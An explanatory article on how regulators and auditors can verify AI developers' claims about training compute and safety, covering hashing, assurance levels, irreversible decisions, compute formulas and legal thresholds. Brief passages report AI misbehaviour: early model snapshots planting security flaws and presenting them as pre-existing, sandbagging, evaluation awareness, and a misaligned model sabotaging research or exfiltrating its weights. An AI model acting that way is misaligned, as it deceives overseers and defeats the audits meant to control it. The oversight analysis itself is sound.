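# Verifying AI Compute and Safety Claims Before Irreversible Decisions

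## What is claimed, who checks it, and what cannot be undone

In artificial intelligence, verification means checking what one party says about the AI systems it builds or runs. That party is usually a company that trains large models, but it may be a data centre owner or a state. A regulator, an outside auditor or a rival government does the checking. Much of the method comes from arms control and cryptography, and the field that combines them is young.

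The UN (2026) noted, when it released the preliminary report of its independent scientific panel on AI, that governments are making consequential decisions about the technology under great uncertainty. Much of their evidence comes from AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* credits the panel with warning that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but points out that the panel's own statements about AI capabilities rely heavily on developers' figures.

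### Three kinds of claim

The simplest claims are about quantity, such as how much computation a developer used to train a model. A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which together hold what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for general readers. Adjusting them takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. A developer might state, for example, that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,600 years for that, and 10,000 such chips, kept perfectly busy, would need 58 days. Regulators care about the figure because some rules apply only above a compute threshold.

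Other claims are scores from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, said in its August 2026 risk report that an unreleased system, "Model 2", scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for the company's own researchers. Its Mythos 5 model had scored 50.3%, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The public cannot repeat the test because it does not have Model 2.

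Safety claims are the hardest to pin down. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is roughly the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It can't be measured directly, so the company's staff judge it from many tests and a good deal of argument, and the wording of their judgement can be wrong. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. The mistake was clerical, but anyone who had read only the summary had been relying on a different claim.

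Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier can establish that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, and still not know whether X and Y were the right limits for the danger in question.

### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

Researchers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In an agreement between states, each may be both, showing its own compliance while checking the other's. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting.

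How thoroughly a verifier must check depends on what it assumes about the prover. Harack and colleagues plan for a "covert adversary", the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's term for a party that follows the rules only to the extent that it could be caught breaking them. A check against such a party can miss some violations as long as it makes exposure likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, so a verifier can rely heavily on random sampling.

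A hash helps an inspector check whether a developer has altered its records. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or make a second file that matches it. So a developer can hand over the hash of its training records today, keep the records secret, and open them to an inspector next year. If the inspector computes the same hash, nobody has altered the records in between, though they may have been false from the start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the prover must later show, on request, that the computing jobs it declared correspond to that traffic.

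### Four routes to an answer

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It names four ways to do this for AI.

Human-led audits need some access and some trust. The EU, the United States and China have all set up oversight of this general type, in which developers report on their own systems, but the Board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checking. Software mechanisms use hashes to create audit trails that are difficult to falsify. Hardware mechanisms collect evidence from the chips or from devices attached to them. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator test a model with code they have both reviewed. The developer keeps the model private, the evaluator keeps the test set private,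 and only the result is revealed. The Board doubts that this would withstand every state's capabilities. Tamper-detecting power meters are cruder but easier to add to existing machines, and they cannot show what a computation is about. The last method is whistleblower protection, which lets employees confirm or contradict what their employer has said.

Baker and colleagues cover much the same ground in six layers. Three are technical, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They judge the three that depend on people the most readily available. How well these work is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. They think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Experts whom the Board consulted disagreed widely about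 hardware for verification between states. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. On those estimates, a verifier who needs an answer within months will rely mostly on people and records.

Whether a claim can be verified depends as much on its type as on the route. The Board's list of things a verifier can check now or soon includes the amount and location of compute, the origin of training data and compliance with testing protocols. It excludes a model's inner workings, because the science of interpreting them is not good enough to convince another party. Claims about compute are therefore much easier to verify than claims about safety.

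### What can be taken back

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The directive did not require this, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so it could not block only foreign nationals.

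The government issued the order because it feared that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had heard only verbal evidence of one narrow method, and that this method exposed nothing other public models could not find. The two sides negotiated over the following weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Whichever side was wrong about the evidence, it could correct its mistake in under three weeks.

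That was possible because the government had the authority to cancel its order, and because Anthropic had kept control of the weights throughout, so cancelling the order had an effect. A decision is irreversible in law when nobody has the authority to revoke it, and irreversible in fact when revoking it would change nothing. Often a decision is irreversible in only one of these senses. For example, a supply contract may forbid a company to cut off a customer, even though its engineers could do so in a minute. A government may also ban a model whose weights are already public, in which case the ban is legally valid but copies of the model keep running.

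The table runs from the easiest decision to reverse to the hardest. The middle of the order is open to argument.

| Decision | What someone can still take back | By whom, and how fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a paid service | All access to the model | The developer, or a government through it; within hours | Whatever users have already done with it |
| Finishing a training run | The weights, by deleting them | The developer; within minutes if no copy has leaked | The know-how, and doubt about other copies |
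| Signing a treaty | Future obligations | The state; usually after months of notice | What inspectors have learned, and the time lost to rivals |
| Letting a model do AI research inside the company | The model's access to tools and systems | The developer; within minutes of noticing a problem | Code, results and later models that it helped to make |
| Exporting chips | Shipments that have not left | The exporting government; at once | Delivered chips, unless the holder cooperates |
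| Publishing weights | The official download and the licence | The developer or the hosting site; within hours | Every copy that anyone has made |

Publishing weights is at the bottom because it cannot be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by further training. Any checking therefore has to happen before release. Publication is not necessarily a mistake, and more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders and let outsiders find and repair flaws.

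Chips pose a milder version of the same problem. A government can refuse the next licence, but machines already in a foreign data centre stay there, and the Board notes that developers can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Security features inside a chip could in principle also be used for enforcement after delivery. Baker and colleagues are wary of this and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

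A state can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, but it cannot recover the information it gave away while it was a member. States have treated this risk very differently across weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, they refused to conclude the chemical treaty until they had solved verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

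Internal use is the stage outsiders most easily overlook. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and expects companies to use their most advanced systems this way for long periods before the public sees them. Tests timed to public release come too late to cover this stage. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what a misaligned model could do during internal use, including sabotaging research and copying its own weights off the company's hardware.

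Anthropic has tried to add a check at this earlier point. Before letting Claude Mythos Preview work as an agent on internal systems, the company held it back for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. It had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as tests run during training suggested that a snapshot (a saved version of the weights) was ready. The 24-hour review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later, monitored use. The company could still withdraw the model then, but it could not undo what the model had already done.

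### Why checks arrive late

Part of the delay is bargaining. Inspectors need to see things that the prover would like to hide for reasons other than cheating, a conflict that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement on chips would be much easier to check if an inspector could find every chip at its declared address, but an army that depends on those chips will not want an adversary to have the addresses. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security services worked. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. So before anyone examines a record, the two sides have to agree on who may see which records, where, and on whose equipment.

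Negative claims, such as "there was no other training run", are a separate difficulty because a state cannot demonstrate them as it can demonstrate an AI capability. Harack and colleagues describe three partial remedies. Verifiers can base their work on declared sites and activities, which are finite in number and which they can inspect, and they can search the declarations for gaps and contradictions. They can also use the limits on computing power. If a known data centre can perform at most 10²⁷ operations in a year, and the verifier has accounted for 97% of this capacity, including idle time, then any hidden run there used at most 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation does not cover undeclared chips, and finding those is a job for intelligence agencies as much as for auditors.

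A model can change while auditors are still checking it. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview, when asked to find security flaws in software, very occasionally planted flaws and presented them as having been there already. Anthropic's monitoring found no clear case of this in the final version. An auditor who had tested only an early snapshot could have reported a fault that was gone by release, or missed one introduced later. The documents change too. Anthropic (2026) published an alignment risk update for the model on 7 April and revised it three days later to narrow which risks certain passages covered. The August risk report described events only up to 15 July, a lag that thezvi thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now looked long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 1 September, less than three months after the June shutdown,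 so an audit of the June models that took all summer would have finished after the company had replaced them.

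## Stating the claim and choosing how sure to be

Any claim first needs to specify a model version, because a company may replace a model before auditors have finished with it. "The model is safe to release" has no version, dates, threshold or list of permitted uses, so no test result would contradict it, and a regulator who accepts it can never show later that it was false.

Suppose an invented developer wants to sell access to a new model. Nobody can test for safety in general, so the developer and the regulator pick one harm, break-ins to company networks. The claim becomes "the model gives attackers little help in breaking into company networks", which is still hard to refute because "little" has no size. They add a test: 40 simulated networks that the auditor built and the developer has never seen, ten attempts at each, and a ceiling of two successes. With the safety filters on, the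 score would partly measure the filters, which attackers may get round, so the auditor turns them off. The developer hands over a hash of the weights to fix the version. The claim now reads:

> The model whose weights have hash H, with its safety filters off and the listed tools available, breaks into at most 2 of the auditor's 40 test networks in ten attempts at each. The claim covers paid access through the developer's own servers until 31 March 2027, or until the developer changes the weights or the tools. A break-in to a third network refutes the claim, as does a model in service whose hash is not H.

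The developer can now be proved wrong, but the claim has become much narrower. It doesn't cover biological weapons or publication of the weights, and two out of 40 may be the wrong ceiling. The expiry clause is based on a proposal for outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

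### Which number to put in the rule

An industry-wide rule needs a number that means the same thing at every company. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese trade report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. A developer can therefore own one of the strongest models in the world and still truthfully say that it stayed under the threshold. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

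On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a test text of N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

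and the perplexity is e to the power L. A perfect predictor would score L = 0. On code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the figure reaches about 50%, and admits to not knowing what they will be.

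Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. The case for perplexity is that this one number has tracked a very wide range of abilities, while the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, adding that crossing the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor the model. Unlike the worked example above, the proposal still lacks a figure for the limit and a description of the evidence that would refute the claim.

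There isn't much time to fill the gaps. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. If the newer trend holds, OpenAI will release a model at 0.70 in about five months. 机器之心 already puts an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732.

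Comparing scores across companies is harder, as Pachocki concedes. Developers test on different texts and cut them into tokens differently. If one developer's software cuts a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.80 per token, the total is 800. If another's cuts the same file into 1,250 tokens and its model scores 0.64, the total is also 800. The two models predict the file equally well, but the second looks much better because its per-token score is lower. Microsoft has suggested dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which removes this distortion. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has also published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could do this because it uses OpenAI's token scheme and had OpenAI's permission to use the test set. Other outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures at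 all, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most damaging is that loss describes only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

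| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they end pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss. To get a poor capability score, however, a company would have to weaken its product or misreport the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch either.

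The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan's evidence is a set of four Claude models that went through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and four models from one company are weak evidence. Against the objection, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this and expects monitoring models to improve too.

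Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The table by itself is a good reason not to rely only on a loss limit. A sensible rule would use compute or loss, which developers know early, to decide which models need a close look, and would base what the developer may do with the finished model on its test results. Outsiders also need to check those results. In Kaplan's comparison, for example, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

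### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can find depends first on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can see everything, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), and can retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. Grey-box access is in between, letting the auditor see some of the internals and remove the safeguards.

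Brundage and colleagues build these types of access into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The dates are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; hidden training runs; any deliberate concealment | Already |
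| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large hidden runs, given good compute records | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
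| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion methods; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests and rely on the company's statements for much of the rest. The sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through the system's programming interface (API) found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors also repeat some of the company's evaluations and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They can then report that they reproduced the results and that the company followed its own release procedure. AAL-2 is also the lowest level at which auditors confirm that the model in service is the one they examined, so the hash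 clause in the worked example already requires AAL-2.

AAL-3 auditors watch large training runs and releases as they happen. They might conclude, for example, that compute records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, several independent teams take chips apart to look for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers and attack the verification system itself. They could then certify that a company is keeping to limits on dangerous retraining, even allowing for attempts to evade the check. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

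By December 2026 the AAL-2 date had passed, and the forecast looks about right on access but too early on institutions. METR spent months studying how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. The company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Auditors at AAL-2 need that kind of evidence, although METR was measuring the pace of research, not checking a safety claim. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors at this level to be accredited. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing a US law to require reviews by government agencies or licensed organisations, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

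The AAL-3 date has not yet arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, which would provide some of the access that AAL-3 requires. But a multiyear engagement could not begin before early 2027, and even then a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 for the highest stakes.

### What auditors see and what they may publish

Deeper access makes an audit more convincing to the auditor, but the public may see very little of the audit. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.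 Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but readers still can't follow its reasoning.

OpenAI faced a similar choice over perplexity. It published its scores, even though they show competitors where it stands, but kept the test set private. Releasing the set would let anyone with access to a model's probabilities check the scores. It would also expose the company's code, and later models could train on it, making the test worthless.

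Some arrangements reduce the conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that boards and some regulators receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. They also want secure test environments that protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried confidential computing for this, using software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For large models, someone outside the company still has to see the secrets. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues give this role to an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

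### Proving that something did not happen

Negative claims, such as "we trained nothing else", are the hardest to verify at these levels. An auditor who inspects a random 20 of a company's 200 declared computing jobs has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular declared job, but no chance of seeing one the company left off the list. More careful sampling doesn't help, and hidden runs stay undetected until AAL-3, where auditors try to account for the computing power itself.

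Limiting a claim to specific sites and dates can make it easier to verify. For example, "No run above 10²⁵ FLOP in these six data centres between January and June" leaves a finite amount of chip time to explain. The parties also have to agree on how to treat chip time that remains unexplained. If it counts in the prover's favour, losing the records becomes a good way to cheat. If it counts against the prover once it exceeds an agreed allowance, an honest company has a reason to keep its records in order, though it will sometimes be penalised for an innocent gap.

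"We found no evidence" is a weaker statement than either version. It describes a search, and its value depends on whether that search would have found the thing if it had been there.

### Matching the level to the cost of error

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They deliberately go little further, but their lists of what each level cannot detect suggest a rule. A decision-maker should choose the lowest level at which nothing on that level's list could cause an irreversible loss. If no such level is available yet, the decision-maker has to change the decision until an available level is enough. If every possible loss is recoverable, the decision-maker can choose a level by weighing the price of the audit against the likely loss from a mistake.

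The first case is a company that wants to publish a model's weights because its tests show no dangerous abilities. Strangers will have years to draw out whatever the tests missed, and AAL-1 audits can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, so AAL-1 is too low. AAL-2 auditors remove the safeguards and look for sandbagging. They can still miss hidden training runs, but those matter little when the decision concerns one known file. Fraud matters more, and a hash at least prevents the company from showing auditors one file and publishing another. AAL-2 is therefore roughly the right level if the auditors have no particular reason to suspect deceit. At any level, somebody may invent a better way of drawing out abilities after publication, so the threshold needs a margin for that. If the company cannot show such a margin, it can sell access and keep the weights.

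The second, harder decision is whether a government should dismantle its own large training programme because a rival state says it has no run above 10²⁶ FLOP. One hidden run would make that statement false, so AAL-1 and AAL-2 are useless here. AAL-3 could reveal a large run, but not if the rival had tampered with the monitoring equipment, which a state may well be able to do. Under the rule, this decision requires AAL-4, which will not exist before late 2027 even on the paper's hopeful estimate. The government should therefore not dismantle anything yet. It could agree to a short, renewable pause and keep its chips and staff, so that if the claim were false it would lose months rather than its whole programme. It should also ask for a different claim, because McCandlish's figures suggest that a rival could stay below 10²⁶ FLOP and still train a frontier model.

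## Checking a reported amount of training compute

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is willing to open its records. The verifier's job then resembles a tax inspector's. The developer may have made a mistake, or chosen a way of counting that suits it, and the verifier has to find out from the developer's own files and whatever outside evidence exists. (Finding a run that the developer kept out of the files altogether takes an inspection of the chips.)

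### Who has to report what

The EU, California and New York have each written a compute threshold into law, but only the EU makes developers hand over the number.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
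| What the total includes | All compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | Same as California |
| Duty to report the figure | Yes, within two weeks | No | No, though the regulator may add one |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main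 training run begins, and a notification can arrive before the model exists. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant digits and describe how the developer calculated it.

The estimate may be wrong by up to 30% of its value. A developer whose honest estimate is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to submit a notification, but it may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP ensures that the actual amount is below the threshold.

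The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since August, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

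California's regulators receive much less information. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer of a covered model must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Neither requirement includes training compute. A company therefore decides for itself whether its training compute is above 10²⁶ operations, and if it decides it is not, the state receives no figure to dispute. The law does protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a covered model. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is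 covered.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word. Large developers must file a statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill lets the new oversight office decide what else the statement must include, so New York could probably demand the compute figure without another law.

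A fourth rule puts the burden on the investor rather than the developer. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that since January 2025 the US Treasury has banned certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and has required notice of others above 10²³. An investor may therefore need to establish how much compute a company used for training before signing a deal.

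### Two formulas and one worked case

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the model. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or weight. Working out how to correct the weights (the backward pass) takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

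C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer that used 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens would get

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

P must be the number of active parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. If the model in this example had two trillion parameters and used 400 billion for each token, using all two trillion in the formula would give 3.0 × 10²⁶, five times the correct figure. The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The European Commission treats this computation as negligible for large models, but a verifier should ask about it if the developer trained on very long documents.

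The second way starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in operations per second, U the share of that peak the chips achieved (the utilisation), and L the running time in seconds. If the same developer used 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, it would get

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

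The two results differ by about 4%, but their agreement is meaningful only if the inputs come from separate records. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed, taken from the first formula, by the operations the chips could have performed. Putting that percentage into the second formula returns the first formula's result, even if that result is wrong. The verifier should therefore calculate utilisation from logs of the run's actual speed, which in this case should show about 3.2 million tokens a second.

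H can also be misstated, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but used the 16-bit peak could report half the true total. The Commission counts all operations the same regardless of precision, and the two US states count integer operations as well, so switching to lower-precision or integer arithmetic does not exempt a model from the rules.

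Small changes in the hardware records can move the model across a legal threshold. If the same chips had run at 50% utilisation for 120 days, the total would have been 1.04 × 10²⁶, above the threshold in California and New York. Over 90 days, the chips would need a utilisation above 64% to pass 10²⁶, which would be surprisingly high for a run of this size. Over 120 days, 48% would be enough, and the Commission assumes 50% in its examples. So the length of the run deserves more of the verifier's time than the exact utilisation does. If the run had lasted less than 58 days, the chips could not have reached 10²⁶ at any utilisation.

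### What goes into the total

Both formulas are easy to apply to a single, clean training run. But real models are built through experiments, data from other sources and repeated training, and the rules differ on how much of this to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a stricter count than any of the three laws. It starts from the principle that developers should count all the compute they used to develop the model, even for work that the final version did not strictly need.

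| Does it count? | EU guidelines | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Writing synthetic training data | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not stated | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No, if only people learned from them | Not stated | Yes |
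| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Safety testing | No | Not stated | No, if it only reduces risks to society |

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate answers as well as to train on them, so a quick calculation can understate the total. Suppose the developer has its finished 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, then trains it on the better half. Generating the answers uses only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on five trillion tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, these raise the total from 6.0 × 10²⁵ to 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that counted only the training step would report 7.2 × 10²⁵. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps ten has to count the compute for all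 100. The same logic should apply to discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, though the guidelines do not mention them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", leaves a wider gap. The EU counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. A student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore stay under the EU threshold even if its teacher was trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which they had distilled some of V3's abilities. New York's original act also covered students of covered models, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, but the amended text has no such clause.

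A reported total can also depend on whether it includes discarded runs. A developer might train three full versions at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and release the best. Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10²⁶, because choosing among the three helped the developer get a good model. The EU would probably count 4 × 10²⁵. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies, recommends leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers hide a large part of their work.

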